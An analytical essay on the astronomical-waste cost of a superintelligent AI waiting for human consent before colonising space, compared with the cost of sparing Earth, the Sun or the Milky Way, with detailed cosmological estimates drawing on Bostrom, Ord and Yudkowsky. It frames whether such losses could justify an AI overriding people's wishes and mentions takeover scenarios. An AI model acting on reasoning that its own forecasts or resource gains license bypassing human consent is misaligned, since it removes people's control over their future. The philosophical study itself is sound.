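# Delay or Matter: What It Costs an AI to Honour Human Wishes, Compared with Sparing Earth

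## The question: an AI that may settle the universe but must respect people

Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of space go unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) for what is lost by colonising space late. Some later writers extended it to a different and much larger loss, that of humanity's whole future through extinction (EA Forum wiki, *Astronomical waste*).

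Suppose somebody builds a superintelligent AI, one that far outstrips people at nearly every intellectual task. It could send probes to other stars and eventually to other galaxies, but it may do only what is morally permissible. It might be wrong for the AI to take Earth apart for raw material, or to start settling space before people have agreed. Either restraint would leave some of the universe unused for a while or for good. How much would each leave unused, and could a loss of that size ever justify going ahead without people's agreement?

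### Bostrom's argument from unused stars

Stars radiate energy into empty space, and nobody can recover it afterwards. An advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support happy lives. Each year without such a civilisation therefore means a loss of potential happy lives, and Bostrom set out to find a lower bound on that loss.

Bostrom began with an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who used the rate at which entropy increases to calculate that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives in our own supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom thought this a poor lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to that.

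So he counted stars instead. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ of them. One star and a planet-sized computer could supply about 10⁴² operations per second, on an estimate he took from the literature on very large computers. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. The number of simulated people who could be alive at one time is then:

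10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain = 10³⁸ people

If each person lives for a century, an assumption Bostrom leaves unstated, a century of delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. A century contains about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which he rounds to 10²⁹.

Readers who doubt that a computer could house a person can use his other figure. He supposes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, which makes 10²³ people in the supercluster. The same division gives a loss of more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives for every second of delay.

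Both figures cover only the Virgo Supercluster, which holds a small part of the resources that a civilisation could colonise. Bostrom stopped there partly because it is harder to be sure that nobody else will get there first in a larger region. His later figure for everything within reach is at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book. That figure is a total over all time, so it isn't directly comparable with the loss per second.

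To turn a count of lives into an amount of value, Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption for a civilisation able to colonise a supercluster. He also needs value to be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less merely because many other people are happy too. Finally, he needs a good life in the distant future to count as much as the same life today. This rules out what economists and philosophers call a pure time preference, which means counting a good for less only because it comes later.

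He thinks the argument still holds if these conditions are loosened somewhat. If diversity is part of what makes a world good, the ten-trillionth life may add less than the first, but the waste is still enormous as long as a significant part of the good keeps adding up. He says the conclusion also holds with "some degree" of discounting, but gives no figure. The simplest assumption to calculate with is that value is linear, so doubling the resources always doubles the value.

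A more basic disagreement is about whether it is a loss when a possible person is never born. Philosophers who hold a person-affecting view think our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist, and that a merely possible person loses nothing by never being born. On this view, delay matters because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive.

Each year of delay loses only a small share of everything attainable, perhaps one part in 10 billion by an estimate on the EA Forum. Figures like 10²⁹ lives a second make any delay sound like an emergency, but Bostrom himself concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Shares are also more useful here because they let us compare a year of waiting with sparing a planet.

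### What people would want on reflection

An AI that respects human wishes has to know which wishes to respect, since people often ask for things by mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early attempt to say what a superintelligence should aim at, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the term "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

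Yudkowsky then applied the same idea to humanity as a whole. His "coherent extrapolated volition", or humanity's extrapolated will for short, is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the reference site Arbital, says more plainly that the AI should do what people now living would want if they knew everything it knew, could weigh all the arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. It should do this only to the extent that most of them would then predictably want the same things.

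Yudkowsky did not want a bare majority to decide, and thought that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where humanity's future depends on choices that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. An AI that faithfully followed humanity's extrapolated will might therefore still conclude that it should delay settling the universe until people had made up their minds.

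It might also conclude that it could start at once, if it trusted its own forecast of what people would want instead of waiting for their actual consent. Yudkowsky saw the danger in relying on such forecasts. He wrote that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are bad at working out what someone else would want and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. But he did not think the same rule would do for something as powerful as a genie, which could fulfil a fatal wish just because Fred insisted on it.

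The 2004 text was not meant as a finished design. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky thought it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because he had confused the procedure an AI should start from with the kind of world it would be nice to live in. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that the proposal extrapolates the wishes of living humans only, so animals and any future digital minds would be considered only as far as humans would care about them. If an AI is about to settle other galaxies, most of the beings its choice affects might be ones whose wishes were left out.

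### Only what morality permits

Another worry is that people might want something vile even after long reflection. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered having the AI do whatever is morally right, but saw that this might be very bad for us, since the right action might not be one we would choose. He therefore sketched a milder goal, in which morality only rules actions out and human wishes decide among the rest. Among the actions that are morally permissible for it, the AI should "take one that humanity's CEV would prefer", where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition.

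The instruction requires the AI to shut itself down in a controlled manner if part of the instruction has no definite meaning, if we are radically confused about what it means, if moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) is false, or if we acted impermissibly in creating an AI with this goal. Bostrom adds in a note that the AI should judge the last condition using an objective sense of "impermissibly". In that sense, a doctor acts impermissibly if she prescribes a drug without knowing that the patient is fatally allergic to it, although in the everyday sense she has done nothing impermissible. Bostrom prefers the objective sense because the AI will probably know more than its makers did.

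How much room this goal leaves for human wishes depends on which moral theories the AI believes. If it believes morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, it can choose among many permissible actions according to our wishes. But it may believe that only the best available action is ever permissible. Bostrom's example is hedonistic consequentialism, on which an action is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that believed this theory might convert everything it could reach into machinery for generating pleasure. Human brains generate pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die, and the AI would consider this permissible.

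An AI limited to permissible actions therefore has to respect people only if morality contains at least one permissibility constraint, which is a rule that makes some actions wrong even when they would produce more value. A rule against taking people's planet without asking them would be an example.

Bostrom's suggested remedy for the hedonistic case was to let the AI turn almost everything into pleasure but keep a small preserve for people, such as the Milky Way. This would sacrifice only a slight fraction of the whole. He did not work out in that discussion how much would be lost by making the AI wait instead.

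### Matter, time and speed

A rule that the AI must leave Earth alone has a spatial cost, which is the share of reachable resources lost by permanently setting some matter aside. For Earth, that share is very small. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

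But according to the same page, the AI would start out on Earth, with oceans to use as coolant and rock to turn into probes, so "refusing to use up the Earth costs time". *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on what might happen to people if AIs seized power, makes a similar judgement about keeping humans alive while industry expands: the main loss of resources would probably come from the slowdown, likely under a month. Giving up Earth's material and keeping the planet alive while the AI builds around it therefore need separate estimates.

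Asking for consent takes time. People have to hear the proposal, argue about it and answer, and they may want decades of deliberation first. They may also have a right to review the AI's plans before it acts, a design choice that Bostrom calls ratification. If the AI waits a century before it starts expanding, it reaches every destination a century later. The delay cost is the share of attainable value lost by starting later.

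A duty to expand slowly causes a delay that grows with distance. If we ignore the expansion of space for now, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes 1.0101 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. At 98%, it takes 1.0204 billion years, so it arrives about 10 million years later.

A permanent refusal can deprive the AI of nearly everything it could have gained. People might hold a standing veto, a continuing right to stop or refuse each further step of expansion, and use it to refuse permanently. The AI would then keep what it had already settled and get nothing more. Bostrom's shutdown clause could have much the same result. He also allows that humanity's extrapolated will might be for the AI to do nothing at all, in which case it should switch itself off.

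### The claim and the steps of the estimate

The claim to test is that an AI which honours human wishes by waiting loses far more than an AI which merely spares Earth's matter. The claim is appealing because Earth is one planet, while a delay affects every star at once. By Bostrom's count, the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, so one second of delay leaves unused as much starlight as an average star emits in 10¹³ seconds, or about 317,000 years.

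Comparing these rates does not settle the matter, because a wait is temporary while a set-aside is permanent, so a short enough wait must lose less than sparing the planet. The answer depends on the set-aside's delay equivalent, which is the length of delay that loses exactly as much. If Earth's delay equivalent were ten thousand years, the claim that waiting loses more than sparing Earth would be false for any consultation people are likely to hold. If it were a fraction of a second, the claim would be true of practically any wait, though the loss might still be a tiny share of the whole.

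The estimate goes in this order:

1. Find the spatial cost of setting aside Earth, the Sun or the Milky Way, as a share of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that something leaving Earth now could ever reach.
2. Find the share of attainable value that a year's later start loses, some of it because galaxies slip out of reach, and divide the spatial cost by this yearly share to get the delay equivalent in years.
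3. Add the time lost by sparing a living Earth during the start-up phase, the period in which industry grows from Earth until it can launch interstellar probes.
4. Replace the single wait with a lower speed of expansion, and then with a standing veto.
5. Drop the assumption that a good counts equally whenever it comes, and compare again.
6. Set against the loss whatever the waiting buys.
7. Look for ways to honour people's wishes that take less time.
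8. Ask whether the loss that remains could make it permissible to override them.

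## The cost in matter: setting aside Earth, the Sun or the Milky Way

To work out the spatial cost of a set-aside, divide it by everything of the same kind that the AI could reach:

spatial cost = amount set aside ÷ amount within reach

If value is linear in matter, the share of value lost equals the share of usable matter set aside. That share is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much of the universe an advanced civilisation could use. If an estimate of that amount is off by a factor of ten, the delay equivalent will be too.

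### What lies within reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) describes the affectable universe, which is everything that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could ever reach. It is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the reachable universe can't be any larger. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. He multiplied the sphere's volume by an estimate of the number of galaxies per unit of volume, got 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounded the result because the estimate is so uncertain. Astronomers may yet find many more small, faint galaxies.

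Ord puts the total mass and energy in the sphere at about 10⁵³ kg, using Einstein's equivalence to express energy in kilograms. About 69% of this is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space accelerate. Most of the rest is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. Ordinary matter, the kind that makes up stars, planets and people, is only about 5% of the total, or 5 × 10⁵¹ kg, and most of it is gas between the galaxies that may be too thin to be worth collecting. According to Ord, dark matter and this thin gas together account for 98% of all matter. Without them, what remains is:

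10⁵³ kg × 31% (matter) × 2% (neither dark nor thin gas) ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg

The usable mass is therefore between 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg and 5 × 10⁵¹ kg, depending on whether the AI can harvest the gas.

The top of Ord's range for the number of stars is hard to reconcile with these masses. He takes the average star to have half the mass of the Sun, or about 10³⁰ kg. At that average, 10²³ stars would have a mass of 10⁵³ kg, as much as everything in the sphere including the dark energy, while 10²¹ stars would have a mass of 10⁵¹ kg, which fits. The lower number is also more cautious here, because it makes each set-aside a larger share of the whole.

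The fraction of its resources an AI gives up depends on how it would have used what it spares. Building material should be compared with all usable mass, and places to settle with the number of stars or galaxies. If the AI would only have collected starlight, the comparison is with the light of all the stars in reach, which Ord puts at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

Starlight may be a poor guide to how much energy is available, though. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. An AI that could use this process would care about mass and hardly at all about light. If somebody found a way to extract energy from dark energy, Ord thinks it would far exceed all other sources, so any matter set aside would be an even smaller share of the total.

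All these totals assume travel at close to the speed of light. The distance a probe can reach is proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, the AI could reach a thousandth as much matter, and Earth's share of that matter would be a thousand times larger.

### Earth and its sunlight

Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kg. Its share of the usable mass is:

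6 × 10²⁴ kg ÷ 5 × 10⁵¹ kg ≈ 10⁻²⁷ if the AI can use all ordinary matter

6 × 10²⁴ kg ÷ 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg = 10⁻²⁶ if it can't use the thin gas

The larger of these shares would be 60 grams if applied to Earth's mass. So an AI that spares Earth gives up about the same fraction of what it could have as someone who owned the whole planet and gave away an egg.

Earth is mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, while elements heavier than helium make up only one or two per cent of a star like the Sun. If the AI were short of these heavier elements in particular, Earth's share could be about a hundred times larger, but still only 10⁻²⁴.

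A planet without sunlight is not much use to the people on it, so sparing Earth also means letting some light through. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considered an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of collectors and leaves a hole for Earth. The cost is Earth's disc as a share of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit:

π × (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

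This is the same one part in 2.2 billion as before. Yudkowsky compared it to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. He argued that an AI with no concern for people would refuse to give up even so small a share, because having plenty is no reason to give some up for something you don't want. An AI under a permissibility constraint does have a reason, so here we only need to know how much it would have to give up.

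The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a share of one star's light. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the AI would have the rest of the reachable universe as well, which makes the true proportion smaller by a factor of something like 10²⁰. Ord's totals give the same factor, since the Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts and all the stars in reach emit 4 × 10⁴⁶. Earth's sunlight as a share of all reachable starlight is therefore:

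4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰

A real hole would probably have to be bigger than Yudkowsky's. Earth receives light from the whole face of the Sun, which is about 700,000 km in radius, and those rays are still converging when they pass Mercury's orbit. If the collectors were there, 58 million km from the Sun, the hole would need a radius of about 430,000 km for Earth to get its full daylight. That is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the shell's area, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. Most of the light through the hole would miss Earth, but the AI could catch it with a second layer of collectors further out.

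Another commenter pointed out that infrared from the collectors would heat Earth in addition to normal sunlight. The AI would have to direct that heat elsewhere or shield the planet from it, which the commenter thought would take few extra resources.

None of this counts the time lost by not using Earth early on.

### The Sun and the Milky Way

People might want the AI to leave the Sun alone entirely. The Sun's mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kg, which is between 4 × 10⁻²² and 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the usable mass. Its share of the light is larger, at 10⁻²⁰, because the Sun is brighter than most stars.

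Whether sparing the Sun is a small sacrifice depends on what you compare it with. In *on eating the sun*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant grants that the Sun is a small fraction of the cosmos but objects that sparing it would throw away orders of magnitude more than anyone ever has. That is true, since by Ord's estimate humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun emits more than 30 trillion times as much. But an AI choosing between sparing the Sun and accepting a delay would face a loss on this scale either way, so it needs to know the relative size of the two losses.

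Bostrom was willing to set aside much more, the whole Milky Way, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). That would leave a hundred billion other galaxies for producing pleasure. Häggström objects that a tiny fraction can still be an enormous number of lives, but this bears on whether the loss is acceptable and doesn't change its size.

By Bostrom's count, the Milky Way is 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies open to colonisation. The share is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ with Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies, and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the count of about 4 billion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what humanity might be left with after superintelligence.

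Counting galaxies understates how much the reserve sets aside, because the Milky Way is much larger and brighter than the average galaxy. Ord puts the Milky Way's output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, which is 10⁻⁹ of all the light in reach. Its share of the usable mass is lower, between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, if it has 10¹¹ stars of average mass (10⁴¹ kg in total).

| Set aside | Share of usable mass | Share of starlight |
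|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10⁻²² to 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| A fixed 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The shares in the table somewhat overstate the loss, because they count whatever the AI gives up as worth nothing. People living in the reserve would produce some value, even if an AI maximising pleasure could have produced far more from the same stars.

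### A fixed share for people

The last row of the table comes from a proposal for dividing resources between people and digital minds, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could be far better than people at turning resources into well-being. Such minds could need few resources to run, be quick to copy, think thousands of times faster than we do, and feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. If all that matters is total well-being, these minds should get all the resources, leaving none for people.

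Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to people, all to the digital minds, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to people. They say that, judged by total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By an ordinary human standard, it may be more than 90% as good as giving people everything, because even 0.01% would make us many orders of magnitude richer than we are now. They therefore think it would be wise to make the split more likely and both extremes less likely, partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality. They think such an arrangement would be harder to sustain once the digital minds vastly outnumber us.

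The 99.99% follows from linear value, but the 90% needs an argument that Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the EA Forum, suggests that they are relying on diminishing returns: once everybody has a very high standard of living, further resources hardly help. It also notes that Bostrom was more sceptical about this in *Astronomical Waste*, where he thought that people might find new, resource-intensive ways of being very well off.

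Shulman and Bostrom's claim roughly holds if each tenfold increase in power adds the same amount to how good things are for people, starting from zero at today's 12 trillion watts. All the starlight in reach is about 3 × 10³³ times that, or 33.5 tenfold steps. A 0.01% share is four steps fewer, so it would give people 29.5 ÷ 33.5, or 88%, of the possible benefit. On the same curve, the Milky Way alone would give them 73% and the Sun alone 40%. If people instead want things that grow in proportion to resources, such as having as many descendants as possible, a 0.01% share gives them only 0.01% of what they could have had.

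On the first of these assumptions, a galaxy looks like a much better trade than the fixed share. Going from the Milky Way to 0.01% of everything would add 15 percentage points to the human side, but the AI would give up 100,000 times as much, measured by starlight.

### If people ask for more

The amount an AI would have to set aside grows with what people claim. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so it would take 800 billion watts just to keep all 8 billion people alive, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. One star for each person would be 8 × 10⁻¹² of the stars in reach. The Local Group, the 55 galaxies including ours that gravity will hold together as space expands, is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. The Virgo cluster, with about a thousand galaxies, is 5 × 10⁻⁸.

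A fixed 0.01% is far more than any of these. It comes to about two million galaxies, or more than ten million stars for each living person. Unlike a named place, it would not become a smaller share of the total if faster probes extended the AI's reach, because the amount set aside would grow too.

Some people would consider even this too little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes leaving humanity with a sliver of the cosmos as giving away resources that, at present, we are the only known intelligent beings able to claim. If humanity's extrapolated will were for every living person to have a galaxy, that would take 40% of the galaxies open to colonisation, by Ord's count. If only 4 billion are open to colonisation, there wouldn't be enough for everyone.

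## The cost of starting late: how much of the universe slips out of reach

An AI that spares Earth gives up at most 10⁻²⁶ of the usable matter. To find how long it could wait before losing the same share, we need to know how quickly the reachable universe shrinks.

### Why galaxies slip out of reach

Galaxies outside our Local Group are moving away from us because the space between us and them is expanding. If the expansion were slowing down, a light beam from Earth could eventually reach any of them. But dark energy is speeding up the expansion, and in the standard model of cosmology the distances to these galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

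To see why this limits how far light can get, imagine a map of the universe drawn to today's scale. We keep using the same map as space expands, so galaxies stay where they are on it while the real distances grow. This year, light covers one light year of the map. Once distances have doubled, it will cover only half a light year of the map each year, and after another doubling only a quarter. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, light could travel forever and still cover only:

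12 billion light years ÷ ln 2 ≈ 17.3 billion light years

The expansion rate is currently slightly higher than that, so the true limit is a little lower, at Ord's 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe lie inside it.

Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but a fast enough probe could still reach those just past that distance, because the expansion also widens the gap between the probe and home.

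### One part in 5 billion a year

Light that leaves a year later misses the year in which it would have covered one light year of the map. The reachable radius therefore shrinks by about one light year for each year of delay. The volume lost is a thin shell at the edge, with an area of 4πr² and a thickness of one light year. Dividing it by the volume of the whole sphere, 4πr³ ÷ 3, gives:

share lost per year = 3 × 1 light year ÷ 16.5 billion light years ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

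That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. His unrounded count of 17.5 billion galaxies gives a loss of about three galaxies a year. He also describes the loss as thousands of stars every second, which fits the lower end of his range for the number of stars:

10²¹ stars × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 6,000 stars per second

Even so, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sees no need to rush, because the share lost each year is so small.

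The loss is nearly proportional to the delay for up to a few hundred million years. After that, each further year of delay removes a smaller share of what the AI could have reached by leaving today. The right-hand column below shows the losses recalculated from the same expansion history.

| Delay | Loss according to Ord | Recalculated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18% |
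| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 17% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 83% |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

Slower probes lose almost the same percentages, because their range shrinks in proportion.

### Burnt starlight and lost years of use

Two other losses are easy to confuse with this one. The first is starlight. While the AI waits, stars keep burning in all the galaxies it will eventually reach. The stars now within reach emit 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and a year of that light has a mass of:

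4 × 10⁴⁶ W × 3.2 × 10⁷ s ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁷ kg

This is between 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the usable mass. An AI that could turn matter into energy would therefore lose thousands of times more from galaxies receding out of reach than from the light stars radiate. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime.

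If the AI could only collect light from stars, that 0.07% would be all it had. For 10²¹ stars averaging 10³⁰ kg, the light totals 7 × 10⁴⁷ kg, and each year of waiting would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of it. That is still only a ninth of the loss from receding galaxies.

Some matter also becomes harder to use as building material. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars ends up in black holes. If a galaxy has 5 × 10¹⁰ solar masses of stars and turns one solar mass of gas into new stars each year, its yearly loss to black holes equals about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of its stellar mass. The AI might still get energy out of the black holes.

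Delay can also reduce the time available to use the resources, but only if there is a deadline. If only fuel limits how long a civilisation lasts, starting a year late just moves the end date back by a year. If everything had to stop a trillion years from now, the AI could reach 99% of the galaxies within the first 100 billion years and would have most of the trillion years to use them, so a year's delay would lose roughly 10⁻¹² of the total.

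Each year of delay would lose much more if there were an earlier deadline. If everything had to stop in a billion years, the AI would still be expanding at the deadline. The volume it had settled would grow with the cube of the time since launch, and its total use of that volume would grow with the fourth power. A year's delay would then lose 4 ÷ 1 billion, or 4 × 10⁻⁹, of that total use, about 20 times the loss from receding galaxies.

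Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives per second counts only the loss from unused starlight, not from galaxies slipping out of reach. The Virgo Supercluster is so close that, by an estimate Sandberg and colleagues cite, our Local Group will not be entirely cut off from it for about 100 billion years.

On Bostrom's assumptions about computers, one star supports 10²⁵ simulated people at a time. At today's output, the 7 × 10⁴⁷ kg of light would last about 50 billion years, or 5 × 10⁸ centuries, so an average star could support 5 × 10³³ lives of a century each. If 6,000 stars in receding galaxies slip out of reach every second, the loss is 3 × 10³⁷ lives per second. This is hundreds of millions of times Bostrom's figure, mainly because he counted only our own supercluster.

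Bostrom compares delay with the risk of extinction by considering how long galaxies last instead. Because they last for billions of years, he argues, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This implies that each year of delay loses less than 10⁻⁹ of the future's expected value. Galaxies slip out of reach at about a fifth of that limit, so the two figures are compatible.

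### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation might even be able to do more computing by waiting. Computers have to erase information, for instance when they correct errors. Under Landauer's principle, the least energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its waste heat. The coldest place to put that heat will eventually be the background radiation that fills space, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. The same energy could then erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits. If a civilisation saved the mass-energy of Earth alone until then, it could do more computing than by using all the mass-energy of the observable universe today.

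They suggest this might be why we see no aliens: advanced civilisations could be "aestivating", which means sleeping through a season that is too warm.

But this is a reason to delay using resources, whereas an AI waiting for consent would delay its departure. Sandberg and colleagues imagine civilisations that expand first, to secure raw materials, and then sleep. Sleeping increases the computation they get from every kilogram by the same factor, so it doesn't change Earth's share of the total or the lost galaxies' share. If the argument is right, the AI loses very little by not computing during the wait, since computing so early would be wasteful anyway, but it still loses the galaxies that slip out of reach.

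Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the gain from waiting is mostly an illusion. The original argument assumes that a computer must dump its disorder into the background radiation, but the universe has many other places to put it. For example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of bits and push the resulting disorder into the colder body until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space.

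Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting gains nothing until a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and exhausted every such difference within it. After that, waiting could help, although they doubt that even this would hold in a more realistic model of the universe. They seem to be right about the physics, because the original argument depends on a restriction that nature doesn't impose today. But the dispute doesn't affect how much of the universe a late departure puts out of reach. Bennett and colleagues even think that the cooling of space gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as it can.

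### The exchange table

Since neither starlight nor a distant deadline adds much, the loss from receding galaxies is a good yearly rate for converting matter into time:

delay equivalent = spatial cost ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year)

For Earth, using the larger of its two shares of the usable mass, this gives:

10⁻²⁶ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ years ≈ 1.7 nanoseconds

| Set aside | Delay equivalent, by usable mass | Delay equivalent, by starlight |
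|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.2 to 2 nanoseconds | 0.8 picoseconds |
| The Sun | 70 microseconds to 0.6 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| The Milky Way | 40 days to 11 months | 5 to 6 years |
| A fixed 0.01% | 550,000 years | 550,000 years |

In one second of waiting, as much usable matter slips out of reach as there is in 600 million Earths, or 5 billion if the AI can harvest the thin gas between galaxies. At the lower rate, one Earth's worth is lost in 1.7 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel half a metre. If the AI were short of the heavier elements that Earth is made of, Earth's share would rise a hundredfold, but the equivalent delay would still be less than a fifth of a microsecond, too short for anyone to hear a question, let alone answer it.

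So any wait that involves asking a human anything loses more than sparing Earth's matter would, and more than sparing the Sun's would.

For larger set-asides, waiting can lose less than giving up the matter. A month's consultation would lose less than reserving the Milky Way, though several years would lose more, at least by mass. A century of deliberation would lose 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ of the total, about as much as giving up six or seven groups of galaxies the size of the Local Group. Letting people deliberate for half a million years, longer than our species has existed, would lose the AI less than giving them 0.01% of everything. Giving each living person a galaxy would take 40% of the total, as much as the AI would lose by waiting nearly 3 billion years.

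An AI that waits a century loses only one part in 55 million of what it could have had, though the loss sounds very large when counted in Earths.

### How much the table depends on its assumptions

If the AI could use only a tenth of the lower estimate of usable matter, Earth's delay equivalent would rise to 17 nanoseconds. The yearly loss is much more certain than the amount of usable matter, provided the standard model of cosmology is right.

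The loss is also less smooth than the table implies, because galaxies slip out of reach a whole group or cluster at a time. A delay of 1.7 nanoseconds has the same expected loss as sparing Earth. But at three galaxies a year, the chance of losing any galaxy during that delay is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, whereas an AI that spares Earth gives it up for certain. An AI that maximises expected value would be indifferent between the two, but one that preferred a tiny risk of a big loss to a certain small one would rather wait than give up the planet.

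Leaving out the most distant galaxies makes the proportion lost to each year of delay only a quarter higher. These galaxies are lost first, but they may matter least, since the AI would have reached them last, after most of today's stars had burnt out. Suppose that a galaxy is worthless unless the AI arrives within 30 billion years. By Ord's estimate, a light-speed traveller could get to half of the reachable galaxies by then. Halving the volume moves the edge inwards to a radius of 13.1 billion light years, and a year's delay still shortens that radius by one light year. The loss becomes 3 ÷ 13.1 billion, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

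An early deadline changes more. If everything had to stop in a billion years, the AI could reach only (1 ÷ 16.5)³ of the volume, or about one part in 4,500, so Earth would be a much larger share of it. Earth would also be in use from the beginning, while most of the other matter would come into use late. Earth's delay equivalent would then be its share of the mass within reach multiplied by the time available:

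10⁻²⁶ × 4,500 × 1 billion years ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ years ≈ 1.4 microseconds

Delay would be more expensive, but sparing Earth would become more expensive still.

### If dark energy is weakening

Ord calculates his horizon by assuming that the density of dark energy never changes. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number called w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and a constant density means w is exactly −1. If w is a little higher, expansion still accelerates, but the horizon is further away. If w stays above −1/3, expansion slows down and no galaxy ever slips out of reach. If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

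In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, released results suggesting that w has changed over time. When they combined their map with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, a changing w fitted the data better than a constant one. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (April 2025) reports the strength of that result as 3.1 sigma.

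A gap of 3 sigma would arise by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they call something a discovery.

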